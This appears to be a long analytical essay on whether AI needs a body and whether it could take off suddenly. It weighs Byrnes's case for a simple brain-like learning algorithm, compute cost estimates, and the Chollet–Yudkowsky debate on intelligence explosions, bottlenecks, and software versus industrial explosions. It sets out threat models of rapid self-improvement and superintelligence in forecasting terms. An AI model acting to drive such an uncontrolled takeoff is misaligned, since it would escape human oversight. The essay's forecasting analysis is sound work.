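These robots learn language before they have a body, which reverses the order of evolution and childhood. RT-2's results suggest that language helps with movement, because knowledge from the web improved its performance in unfamiliar situations. So movement doesn't have to come first, but the robots' weakness at recovering from mistakes suggests that reading about the physical world can't replace practice in it, at least for physical skills.

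### Borrowed grounding

Defenders of embodiment can object that most of these successes depend on human bodies. Language models learned from text written by people who could see, walk and handle things, and that text reflects how bodies work. A model can produce the sentence "stoves burn" because many people who have touched stoves wrote about it. On this view, the model's grounding comes from those people's physical experience, so its achievements don't show that intelligence can exist without bodies.

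Even the Riemann proof, which contains far more new code than borrowed code, builds on human work. It uses Mathlib, a library of mathematics that people started, and a method from Stepanov. Rubinstein's guide lists the published results that the proof uses.

But human mathematicians borrow in the same way. None of them worked out number theory from their own experience of counting pebbles. If borrowing ruled out intelligence, most human expertise wouldn't count as intelligence either.

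A defender can reply that people begin with some grounding and use it to understand what they read. *What General Intelligence Requires* notes that an agent whose symbols aren't connected to the shared world could not be a witness in court. A model can repeat what a thousand witnesses said about a road accident, but it can't add an observation of its own. This limits its ability to answer questions about particular events that nobody has described. It matters less for working out what follows from the testimony, which is closer to what a judge does.

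Xu and colleagues found that models agreed with people least about movement. This is another problem for the objection that models can reason only because text gave them bodily experience second-hand. If that were true, we would expect them to have absorbed a lot of that experience. Either advanced mathematics needs very little knowledge of movement, or the small amount that text conveys is enough.

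If the objection is right that a model can inherit what it needs from text, then a new system doesn't need a body of its own, and the developmental claim is false as a claim about each individual agent. The constitutive claim also fails, because it requires bodily activity to be present whenever thinking occurs, and the activity behind the text was done years ago by other people.

The weaker claim still stands that someone had to have a body, even if the AI system itself doesn't need one. This is true of every language model so far, since people with bodies wrote the text it learned from or built the systems that generated it. But intelligence might have been able to begin another way. AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself, given the rules but no human games. Go is far too narrow to show that general intelligence could start the same way, so we don't know whether a system that had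 never received any human knowledge could learn to reason as broadly as a person.

That uncertainty has little practical effect on anyone building an AI now, because people have already written the text, and developers can copy it as often as they like without sending machines to gather physical experience.

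## Could an AI built on the brain's principles take off suddenly?

It could if human intelligence comes from a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, makes the fullest current case that it does. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden leap in AI ability.) He expects a small team to turn an obscure research project into a superintelligence, by which he means an AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. His argument runs roughly like this:

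1. The human cortex proves that a fairly simple core of intelligence exists.
2. Language models don't have it and never will, however much developers train them.
3. An AI that has it will need very little computation, perhaps one gaming GPU (a graphics chip), even for training.
4. Once such an AI does anything impressive, getting from there to superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 person-years of further research.
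5. So the passage from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligent will take between zero and two years.

A sudden takeoff could still be years away, since Byrnes guessed in June 2025 that the discovery was probably 5 to 25 years off. His range for the length of the takeoff includes two years, which is too slow to count as fast as defined here, so only the shorter part of that range qualifies. A takeoff of any length in the range would be unexpected, though, because he thinks the algorithm would interest only a few specialists until just before the end.

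### One brain design

Byrnes thinks the cortex runs much the same learning algorithm throughout. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do. He argues that if any of these theories were correct and complete, programmers could turn it into a simulation that sees, talks, controls a body and founds companies, but so far people have built only toy simulations. So people know that a powerful learning algorithm exists but can't yet write it down.

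The argument can also start from the whole brain, without assuming that the cortex is uniform. The instructions for building the brain fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to change them after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this one brain design invented farming, science and rockets.

Byrnes expects a single AI design to be just as versatile. A person can learn to steer an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, without anyone running a research project first. He thinks an AI with the core of intelligence likewise wouldn't need engineers to write robotics software for it, because the AI itself would already be good robotics software.

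The brain proves that some algorithm can do all this, but it is much weaker evidence that the algorithm is simple. One commenter on the essay estimated the genetic code for the brain at about a megabyte, the equivalent of perhaps 20,000 lines of software. That is small for a program, but it could still require many separate discoveries, each of which could take years.

### Why the last stretch might be short

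Language models get most of their ability by learning to imitate what people wrote in similar situations. Byrnes thinks imitation made them capable quickly but can't take them far beyond what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did with Go. Byrnes gives the example of Nicaraguan Sign Language, which children created without a grammatical language to copy.

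An AI built on the brain's principles would be very hard to get working. But Byrnes thinks any obstacle to superintelligence would also have kept it from being useful. By the time it could do something that language models can't, its developers would have done most of the work needed for superintelligence. They could then add neurons, run it faster, and make copies that share what they learn. He pictures the result as "a million super-speed telepathic scaled-up John von Neumann clones".

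One objection is that developers would use speed and copying earlier, to make up for the weaknesses of a half-finished system, so the gains would arrive gradually. Byrnes answers that a gradual takeoff would require an obstacle that let the AI impress people but kept it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. He adds that neuroscientists have published about 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, which developers could use as soon as they understood the outline. I think the weakest part of his case is its reliance on his not being able to imagine an obstacle, because researchers often fail to foresee what will hold them up.

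### Two routes through Bostrom's formula

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom summed up what determines the speed of a takeoff:

rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system more intelligent by further effort. Nobody has agreed units for either, but invented numbers show how the formula works:

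| Situation | Optimisation power | Recalcitrance | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AI systems take over AI research | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| Someone finds a simple core of intelligence | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |

People who expect AI-driven research to cause a fast takeoff usually assume that recalcitrance is high and rising, but that AI will increase research effort even faster. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of this kind, has millions of person-years of research between the first impressive AI and superintelligence. Only AI could do that much work in a short time. Byrnes's upper estimate is 30 person-years, which 15 people could complete in two years without AI.

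He accepts that AI systems might also improve themselves, but thinks this would only shorten the end of an already short process. He argues that by the time an AI is excellent at AI research, it will be excellent at most other things too, and the controversial part of the takeoff will be over.

If AI systems take over research, their developers will probably notice, and others may hear about it. A sudden fall in recalcitrance might give less warning, because it could come from a single idea in an obscure paper.

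### The price of a human lifetime

Byrnes expects training to take about 1,000 times less computation than developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so his estimate comes to about 2 × 10^22. He doesn't defend the estimate in the essay, and says it depends on his opinions about what the brain computes.

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* makes a similar estimate from the length of a human life. A person's brain may perform roughly 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime. That much computation cost about $200,000 in mid-2025 and should cost about $30,000 five years later. Spread over 30 years, or nearly a billion seconds, it is about 3 × 10^14 operations a second, close to the figure Cannell uses for the brain. At the 2025 price, Byrnes's smaller estimate would cost about $13,000.

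Byrnes expects researchers to use about ten H100s, a common data-centre chip. Ten of them can perform at most about 10^16 operations a second, so they would need at least 23 days to do the computation he estimates and nearly a year to do the amount the commenter estimates. Byrnes expects training a system from scratch to adult human ability to take perhaps two weeks. A system that learned in two weeks what takes a person 20 years would be learning about 520 times as fast.

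Once computation is cheap enough, researchers can afford to experiment, but they still need to work out what to try. Another commenter asked why anyone should count the computation in one lifetime instead of all the computation evolution needed to produce the brain. Shulman and Bostrom's lowest estimate for simulating that evolution is about 3 × 10^38 operations, a million billion times as many as in one lifetime. The first commenter replied that both figures deserve some weight, though evolution was very wasteful. That is reasonable, so cheap computation is a reason to take Byrnes's scenario seriously, but not to expect it within a few years.

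### Why hasn't anyone found it?

Byrnes suggests that a far better kind of AI could be possible even though companies have spent billions of dollars looking for better AI and haven't found it. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare when so much money is at stake, but they do happen. For instance, people took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians have failed to prove despite a million-dollar prize. He suggests that both its proof and the core of intelligence might turn out to be elegant but hard to find.

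Seventeen months later, Alpöge and Claude proved it. Byrnes's comparison still works, because it needs only the idea that a problem can go unsolved for a long time despite everyone's efforts and then be solved quickly. There was also little warning. In August 2026, three months before the proof, Anthropic announced that Claude had tried to resolve the hypothesis, failed, and produced a related result by accident. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* told readers that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier.

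But the Riemann proof fits poorly with Byrnes's prediction that language models would help researchers find the new kind of AI only in the way Google or a software library does. A language model contributed central ideas to the proof. If language models can do the same for AI research, the discovery may come sooner than he expects, and at a large company with plenty of chips rather than in a basement. Byrnes says he doesn't much mind who makes the discovery, since his main concern is what happens afterwards.

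The comparison is also limited because Lean can check a proof, but there is no such test for a learning algorithm. Researchers have to train it and see what it can do, so they could overlook a good idea or spend years on a bad one.

### Will language models get there first?

Byrnes replies to this objection that they won't get there, "not soon, not ever". He states this in the essay as a belief and doesn't argue for it.

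Byrnes gave some reasons in a February 2026 interview. A language model stores most of its knowledge in its parameters, which normally stay fixed after training. Anything it works out later must fit in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Byrnes thinks a model might invent a new concept this way, but couldn't spend months building further concepts on it. He imagined sealing millions of language models in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore and no new training data. People in a similar position invented science, but he doubts the models would.

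He also gave an example from motor control. He thought a fast language model would still be pretty bad at steering an oddly shaped robot body with a joystick after a month of practice, if it had no reinforcement learning.

Developers could keep training a model on its own discoveries. Byrnes expects this to fail eventually, because the model would also learn its own mistakes, which would lead it to make more. This problem is serious in subjects where mistakes are hard to spot, but less so in mathematics, where the proof checker Lean can reject faulty proofs before a model learns from them.

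By then he was already admitting that language models could do more than he would have guessed. In June 2026 he said he regretted using the word "plateau" for their future, though he basically stood by his earlier view. He pointed out that chess engines keep getting better at chess and still aren't going to take over the world. He now says that language models may keep improving at some things but will always be bad at others that matter. This claim is easier to defend but harder to test unless he names those things in advance. He has named at least one, which is founding a company and building it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human help.

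The events of 2026 weaken this premise more than any other. Language models had no existing proof to copy for either the Riemann hypothesis or the Unique Games Conjecture. People have also been wrong before about what AI must be missing. In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that he and many others once expected the secret of intelligence to involve self-reference. Today's models can discuss themselves, though developers never had to build that in. In *AI and Human Self-Understanding*, Neuroskeptic (2026) takes seriously the idea that language models and people have converged on some of the same principles of thought. If they have, language models may already contain part of the core that Byrnes is looking for.

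Some evidence still supports Byrnes. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. Alpöge guided Claude for about six weeks, which falls far short of running a company for years. The models that Epoch AI tested also tended to reuse existing ideas, as Byrnes would expect.

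Better language models would even make his kind of takeoff more surprising if it happened. A new kind of AI attracts attention when it does something that existing AI can't, and finding such a thing to do was much harder in late 2026 than in June 2025. So the new AI might stay obscure for longer and be closer to superintelligence when people noticed it.

### Would a weak version come first?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made the most detailed objection in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. New technologies usually work badly at first, so he expects someone to build an inefficient version of the new AI on a huge cluster of chips, and to use it for much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. Developers could also combine it with language models, so its first gains would look like a continuation of existing progress.

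Byrnes doubts that adding a system that learns by copying text would help a brain-like AI. He imagines a module in a woman's brain that makes her repeat whatever she has heard others say in the same situation. It would hinder her learning by stopping her from asking "huh?" when she didn't understand. Greenblatt replied that people do learn from imitation, and that engineers only need to find some way to use human data. He seems right, since engineers could add such a system even if the brain doesn't learn that way.

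Another commenter argued that natural selection keeps a change only if it is useful at the time, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many improvements that each helped a little. If there are 20 of them, developers might find a few, build something impressive, and then need years to find the rest. Byrnes answered that an AI without all the essential parts wouldn't do anything that language models can't already do. A third commenter made a better point in his favour. Engineers developed the steam engine in stages that each worked, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place, and the same could happen to people who copy the brain.

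Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* asks how new a paradigm would need to be. Neural networks date from the 1950s and the transformer from 2017, and an AGI would very likely still use neural networks and might keep much else. A commenter who had modelled the basal ganglia thought the cortex does roughly what transformers do, and that language models mainly lack the parts of the brain beneath it. If so, developers could add those parts to a language model. Byrnes replied that developers already know about and use the useful ones, such as learning from rewards.

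Greenblatt and Byrnes also disagree about how much computation separates human ability from superintelligence. Greenblatt measures ability in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people differ (one is 15 points on an IQ test). He estimates from the history of Go programs that ten times as much computation added 2 to 4 standard deviations. He expects the same increase to add about 1.2 for AI in general around the level of top human experts, though he thinks 4 to 6 is possible.

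Suppose that superintelligence begins three standard deviations above the best humans. If each tenfold increase in computation adds *g* standard deviations, reaching superintelligence takes 10^(3/*g*) times as much computation as matching the best humans. The total cost depends on the cost of the starting system. Byrnes's estimate implies about $13,000 for human-level AI. Greenblatt suggests that an early system might need 1,000 times a human lifetime's computation to match top experts, which would cost about $200 million at the commenter's price.

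| Gain per tenfold increase (*g*) | Computation needed | Cost, starting from $13,000 | Cost, starting from $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 320 times as much | $4 million | $63 billion |
| 2 | 32 times | $420,000 | $6 billion |
| 4 | 6 times | $75,000 | $1 billion |
| 6 | 3 times | $42,000 | $600 million |

These figures are rough, and counting Byrnes's human-level AI as equal to the best humans favours his argument. But they show how much that argument depends on human-level AI needing little computation. If he is right about the computation needed at the start, a small company could reach superintelligence even at the slowest rate of gain. If Greenblatt is right, the developers might need better algorithms or far more chips, and either could take years.

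Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100s, or the equivalent, will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. This is a much narrower prediction than Byrnes's zero to two years. Greenblatt also gives about a 10% chance that a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress will happen before AI can fully automate AI research. He counts the huge investment in AI as evidence of about two to one against the sudden scenario, which would lower the confidence of someone who believed in it from 90% to 82%.

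### What the history of language models suggests

Greenblatt pointed out that an explanation of the core of a modern language model would fit in about 30 pages, but developers needed years of research to get this far. If a simple idea took that long to refine, a brain-like algorithm might too.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, replies that most of those years weren't spent improving learning algorithms. He credits the transformer with a large gain and everything since 2018 with perhaps another factor of ten. He attributes the rest mainly to better data, faster chips and software adapted to those chips.

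Byrnes relies on Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues' *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models one at a time, they could account for a gain of less than tenfold. Byrnes attributes much of the gap to scale. If the transformer is ten times better than older networks in a small model and a hundred times better in a large one, efficiency seems to improve tenfold as models grow, even though nobody has changed the algorithm.

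Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small language model that matches the 2019 model GPT-2. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, and training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. He splits this factor of 600 into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for software optimisation and 8 for better data, but calls this only a plausible breakdown.

In July 2026 he added a note to *Foom & Doom 1* in which he applies this to takeoff. To the extent that language models did need a long series of improvements, he thinks it was because they depend so heavily on data and computation. A brain-like AI would need little of either, so developers could test ideas quickly and soon get close to the best version of the algorithm.

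Other estimates of progress are much higher. The final estimate in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2026) is that the computation needed to match a capability other models already have falls by a factor of about 20 a year, with a range from 2 to 200. This doesn't directly contradict Byrnes, because developers who are catching up can train on the output of stronger models, which he counts as better data.

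Scale may be a bigger problem for him. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* observes that many past improvements helped large models more than small ones, and concludes that this could support or undermine an intelligence explosion driven by better software. If brain-like algorithms behave the same way, a researcher with one gaming GPU might never see how good an idea is. Someone with a large cluster would then have to make the discovery, which could still come as a surprise.

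Byrnes doesn't consider the history of language models strong evidence either way. It makes a short final stretch of development somewhat more believable, but nothing in 2026 tested his estimate of 0 to 30 person-years, because nobody has yet built the kind of AI the estimate is about.

### What the body contributes to the argument

Byrnes's argument depends on intelligence being separable from a physical body, mainly because that would make training fast and cheap. A robot can't live through 20 years of experience in two weeks, but an AI that learns from text, simulation or many streams of experience at once might. A small team could also train such an AI without building robots.

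He expects the same algorithm to reason and to control a robot, so his prediction doesn't require engineers to remove the brain's motor functions. He also doesn't claim that evolution wasted most of the brain on movement. Keeping only the cortex would cut the number of neurons by a factor of about 5.4, far less than the thousandfold reduction in computation he predicts.

The speed of takeoff depends more on how simple the brain's algorithm is than on whether intelligence needs a body. If intelligence doesn't depend on a body, but the algorithm combines 20 innovations that each take years to find, takeoff would probably be slow. If Byrnes is right about the simple core, but an AI needs a simulated body to learn, a sudden takeoff would still be possible. Even if the simulation made training a hundred times as expensive, the cost would rise only from $13,000 to $1.3 million.

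Motor control might matter more as a warning sign. Byrnes allows that an early version of the new AI could make money in robotics while most people ignored it. Language models are still weak at controlling bodies, so a new algorithm could stand out in robotics before it outdid them at reasoning. A program that learned to control any unfamiliar robot within hours, as a person can, would be a reason to examine how it learns.

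## Does the need for a body or for physical action rule out a fast takeoff?

The need for a body or for physical action probably doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, though physical limits could delay many of its effects by years. Some people think intelligence is always specialised to a particular body and situation, so improving a brain on its own can't raise it very far. Others accept that a mind without a body could become extremely intelligent, but think it would still have to wait for experiments, factories and robots.

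### Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion

François Chollet, who created the neural-network software Keras, argued for specialisation in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky quoted it at length and answered it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. Chollet's target was the "seed AI", Yudkowsky's term for an AI slightly better than people at solving problems, which designs a better AI, which designs a better one still. Chollet argued roughly as follows:

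1. No method of solving problems works best on all possible problems, so there is no general intelligence.
2. Human intelligence is specialised to the problem of being human, with a human body, upbringing and culture.
3. Improving the brain alone therefore soon stops helping, because the body and the environment hold it back.
4. So AI will improve at the pace of civilisation as a whole.

He compared improving only the brain to speeding up only the conveyor belt in a factory.

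### No free lunch

The first premise comes from the no free lunch theorem, a mathematical result that no method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. For example, three coin flips have eight possible sequences, and two of them begin with two heads. One of those two ends in heads and the other in tails, so someone who gives all eight sequences equal weight learns nothing about the third flip from the first two. The same reasoning applies after a thousand heads in a row.

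Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but points out that we don't live in a world where every sequence is equally likely. In our world, a coin that has landed heads a thousand times will almost certainly land heads again. Methods that learn from the past therefore beat chance on a wide range of real problems, and some work on a wider range than others.

His example is Laplace's rule of succession. Suppose someone knows nothing about a coin's bias and has seen *M* heads and *N* tails. The rule gives:

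probability that the next flip is heads = (*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 1/2 before any flips and 5/6 after four heads and no tails. The table compares it with a rule that always predicts a 73% chance of heads, using three coins that each behave typically for 200 flips.

| True chance of heads | Heads in 200 flips | Fixed rule's prediction | Laplace's prediction |
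|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 146 | 73% | 72.8% |
| 50% | 100 | 73% | 50% |
| 7% | 14 | 73% | 7.4% |

The fixed rule is perfect for one coin and bad for the other two. Laplace's rule starts out less accurate on that coin but becomes accurate on all three with more flips, which is what Yudkowsky means by "more general". People are more general still. If a coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule ends up giving heads a one-in-three chance, while a person spots the pattern and predicts nearly every flip.

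This reply succeeds because, if the theorem ruled out general intelligence, it would also rule out any general advantage of people over octopuses, yet people have survived on the Moon, which octopuses can't do. But the coin example doesn't show how far beyond people a more general learner could get, or how quickly anyone could build one.

### A human brain in an octopus

Chollet questioned whether a newly created human brain would learn to use eight limbs, or survive more than a few days, if someone put it into the body of an octopus at the bottom of the ocean. He wrote that the human brain has built-in expectations of hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes on a moving head, and that it needs these expectations to start controlling its body.

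Survival is a poor test, because a newborn left alone wouldn't survive long in its own body either. A better test is whether the brain could learn to use the limbs. Yudkowsky allows that the human motor cortex might be like the fixed rule, unable to learn any other body. It might also be like a version of Laplace's rule that starts as if 72 heads and 26 tails had already come up. That version initially gives heads a 73% probability, but adjusts the estimate after each new flip.

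Yudkowsky suggests that a learner with built-in expectations could learn the true rate of a 7% coin after another thousand flips. This is slightly optimistic, because after a thousand typical flips it would still predict 13%, and it would need about 6,500 to get below 8%. So built-in expectations can slow learning considerably without preventing it.

Evidence from people favours the second possibility. In people born without arms, the arm area of the motor cortex controls other parts of the body, and babies may gain control of their limbs only gradually over their first year. Neither case is close to controlling an octopus's body, but a motor cortex that could control only the standard human body would be unlikely to develop this way.

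Even if the motor cortex is that narrow, reasoning may not be. People learn to drive cars and fly aircraft, which our ancestors never did, by combining deliberate thought with simple controls. Yudkowsky expects people at a console could learn to steer an octopus-like robot in the same way. They could also use Keras to train a program to control the arms, which he thinks is closer to what a seed AI would do.

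He adds that brains faced no selection pressure to control bodies they would never have. If our ancestors had sometimes found themselves in random bodies, they would probably have evolved a motor cortex that could adapt to them. The limits of our motor cortex therefore reflect what natural selection favored, and engineers can aim for other abilities.

Chollet is right that any mind needs some experience to master a new body, but the effect on takeoff depends on how much it needs. If an AI took three days to learn to control an octopus's body, the delay would be three days. Nothing in Chollet's thought experiment suggests that it would take thirty years.

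### Feral children

Chollet also argued that intelligence depends on upbringing. He wrote that children who grow up in the wild "become effectively animals" and can't acquire language later, although he admitted that the evidence is scarce. If he is right, a human brain needs a culture as well as a body to develop human intelligence.

Yudkowsky compares children's need for other people with the visual cortex's need for light in childhood, without which it doesn't develop properly. Light was always there, so the wiring could depend on it to finish developing. He expects that if one child in ten had grown up in total darkness, the eye would have evolved to send the brain practice patterns of its own. Children have also always had other people around them, so brain development could rely on their presence. Feral children would then show that human brains depend on company, but not that every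 possible intelligence does.

This is a good reason not to draw conclusions about machines from feral children, but it leaves open how much culture contributes. Yudkowsky's evidence that a machine can do without culture is AlphaGo Zero, which started with no human games and surpassed everything people knew about Go after three days of playing against itself. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, unlike most of what people learn from each other.

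The disagreement matters less now than it did in 2017, because language models learn a great deal of human culture from text. Even if every intelligence needs a culture, an AI can learn ours without growing up among people.

### Is the environment the bottleneck?

Chollet's strongest point is that the environment limits what a brain can achieve. A gifted person 10,000 years ago couldn't read and probably spoke a language with fewer than 5,000 words, so the same brain would have accomplished much less than it could today. Chollet thinks our surroundings still limit us more than our brains do. Otherwise, he argues, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve problems nobody else could and take over the world.

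The argument from high IQs is weak because people's brains are so similar. Yudkowsky imagines an ability that requires ten genetic parts, each present in half the population. Only about one person in 1,000 would have all ten (0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024), too few for natural selection to favour the parts effectively. Complex new machinery therefore has to spread to nearly everyone before evolution can build on it. Einstein had much the same machinery as other people, and his brain wasn't 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than theirs, so his life isn't evidence of what such a brain could do.

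The argument about bottlenecks is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster, with access to computers but not to new physical experiments. He guesses that they might make progress only 50 times faster, because they would have to wait for their programs to run.

A standard formula shows how much waiting this allows. If a share *w* of research time goes on waiting for things that don't get faster, and everything else gets *s* times faster, the overall speedup is 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*). With thinking 1,000 times faster:

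| Share of time spent waiting | Overall speedup | Time for ten years of research |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 5 years |
| 10% | 10 times | 1 year |
| 2% | 48 times | 11 weeks |
| 0.1% | 500 times | 1 week |

So Yudkowsky's guess holds only if researchers spend no more than about 2% of their time waiting. He also guesses that chips 1,000 times faster would speed up today's research by at most a factor of five. If the true factor were close to five, researchers would be spending about 80% of their time waiting for computers, and faster thinking could then speed up their work by only a quarter.

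The two guesses can both be right only if researchers change how they work. Yudkowsky expects them to switch to smaller experiments that finish sooner. That would help, but many past improvements to AI worked better in large models than in small ones, and small experiments might miss future improvements like these.

In a later interview on the AI Podcast, *François Chollet*, Chollet called self-improvement "absolutely a real thing". He said it typically doesn't lead to an explosion, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. This version of his argument is better because it doesn't need the no free lunch theorem or the octopus. But as the table shows, a bottleneck can prevent most of the possible speedup and still leave a fast takeoff.

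Chollet's essay makes the stronger claim that self-improving systems progress in a straight line or level off. Yudkowsky objects that the world economy has grown exponentially because people keep finding ways around whatever runs short. This refutes the claim as a general rule, but it isn't evidence for a fast takeoff, because exponential growth can be slow. An economy that grows by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double.

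Yudkowsky also agrees with Chollet that science has progressed at a roughly constant rate in recent decades, and he mostly blames human bureaucracies for the lack of acceleration. If discoveries are instead getting harder to make, AIs doing research would have the same problem.

### Learning from real problems

A related objection is that a system needs problems to practice on, and for work like running a hospital, those problems come from the real world at the speed of real events. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers a version of this objection in which AI needs millions of recorded examples of every job and companies take years or decades to collect them. It concludes that a shortage of data would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating.

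That seems right for AI research itself, because a computer can supply the task and much of the feedback. A researcher can train a small model, measure how well it performs and try again without leaving the data centre. Hospital management is different, because nobody can test ideas on a thousand copies of the same hospital. A takeoff could therefore produce an AI that is far better than people at designing AI but still inexperienced at many other jobs. It might then be able to learn those jobs from much less data than today's models need, since people already do.

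### Research before plumbing

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) uses the paradox to predict which jobs AI will take over first. His predictions suggest a fast takeoff, even though the paradox implies that machines will have trouble with physical work, which might seem to be a reason to expect a slow one.

Erdil agrees with Moravec that evolution has refined old skills the most, but adds that it refines a skill heavily only if the skill also makes a big difference to how many descendants an animal leaves. Basic communication is old, but being good at it brought little advantage among animals that were mostly bad at it. AI should therefore catch up with people first at the skills evolution has refined least, especially those for which developers can collect more data than a person sees in a lifetime.

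He thinks movement seems easy because people are about equally good at it. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as someone else's, but one mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another. He suggests that the more the best people at a task outperform typical people with the same amount of training, the sooner AI will take over that task.

This rule of thumb may conflict with one of Erdil's examples. He lists surgeons, along with plumbers and car mechanics, among the workers who will be hard to replace, but the rule implies that AI will take over surgery early if the best surgeons are much better than average ones. He describes the rule as only one signal among many, though.

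Erdil expected AI to take over software engineering early, along with the abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research. His prediction has held up well so far. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that by August 2026, researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (not the Narayanan who wrote with Ma) rejects the paradox. The Berkman Klein Center's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) reports his view that it has more to do with the values of AI technologists than with facts. This could happen if people remember the tasks that fit the pattern and overlook the many that are easy, or hard, for both people and machines. That is a fair reason not to treat the paradox as a law. In January 2026, Narayanan also called superhuman AI reasoning a myth, but that view became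 harder to defend after Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November.

Erdil makes no claim about the speed of takeoff. But if AI can take over AI research long before plumbing, it could be improving itself while people still do most physical work, and Moravec's paradox would delay robots but not the takeoff.

### Software and industrial explosions

In a software explosion, AI systems find better algorithms for existing chips. In an industrial explosion, robots and factories build more robots and factories. Either could start without the other, and they would probably proceed at very different speeds.

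*The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic had warned that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion and had urged governments to act.

Recent progress gives a rough idea of how fast software could improve. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that algorithms become six times as efficient each year, which means their efficiency doubles about every 4.6 months. If AI made research ten times faster, and ideas got no harder to find, efficiency would double every two weeks and increase a thousandfold in under five months, without any new factories. Ideas probably would get harder to find, and a doubling in efficiency isn't a doubling in intelligence, so this is closer to a best case than a forecast.

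Binder calculates how fast industry could grow if AI could do all human work. He uses 2017 input-output tables for 402 American industries, which record what each industry buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore used to make aluminium. He combines these tables with John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest an economy can grow by reinvesting its own output.

The American economy can't expand that fast today because nobody can manufacture workers. Extra factories would have no one to run them, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. If factories could make their own workers, much more output could go into further growth.

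| What doubles | Time to double |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency, at the recent rate | 4.6 months |
| The same, with research ten times faster | 2 weeks |
| Output of a fully automated economy | About 1 year |
| The same, if it reinvests only half its output | 20 months |
| Electricity generation, starting from today's economy | About 4 years, then another 2 for the next doubling |

Binder estimates that construction delays would lengthen the one-year figure, but that it would stay well under two years. He expects the first doubling of total production to take longer, several years, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them.

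All of Binder's figures for industry are too slow for a fast takeoff, which would take days to months, but a software explosion might be quick enough. His calculation assumes 2017 production methods and no new technology, so a superintelligence could probably beat his figures. It would first have to redesign the factories, though, and then wait for someone to build them.

Some jobs might also be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, they could leave the other 19 to machines, and production could grow 20-fold before a shortage of workers limited it. This assumes that people can move freely to the remaining jobs, but if the remaining job were brain surgery, most former accountants couldn't do it.

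### Would a general AI already know how to use a robot?

An industrial explosion also requires AI that can control robots. Byrnes thinks his hypothetical brain-like AI could do this without separate robotics software, because people can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours. Binder similarly argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, because jobs such as designing machines and animating characters require it to reason about space and predict how objects move.

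People have done skilled work through machines for decades. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and others have built underwater structures and performed surgery this way. The hardware can be simple. Binder points out that amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

This is strong evidence that hardware isn't the main reason robots are clumsy, but weaker evidence that a system good at reasoning would be good at movement. A person who operates a remote manipulator has usually spent decades using their own hands, and Moravec's explanation implies that evolution gave them a very good system for learning to do so. Many of the children in Zappa's study drove powered wheelchairs despite having moved very little, so steering may not require much experience of movement, though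 threading a needle with a robot arm probably requires more.

Binder's claim is also close to true by definition. Operating a robot arm from another building is a remote job, so an AI that can do every remote job can do that one. A sceptic can accept this but argue that such an AI may arrive much later than one that can do research.

Byrnes's version is more plausible for the kind of AI he has in mind, which would use the same learning algorithm that lets people master new machines. He doubts that language models could do the same, and today's general-purpose robots still need human help when something unusual happens. But robots are improving, and Binder notes that they can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers.

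### How fast could factories make robots?

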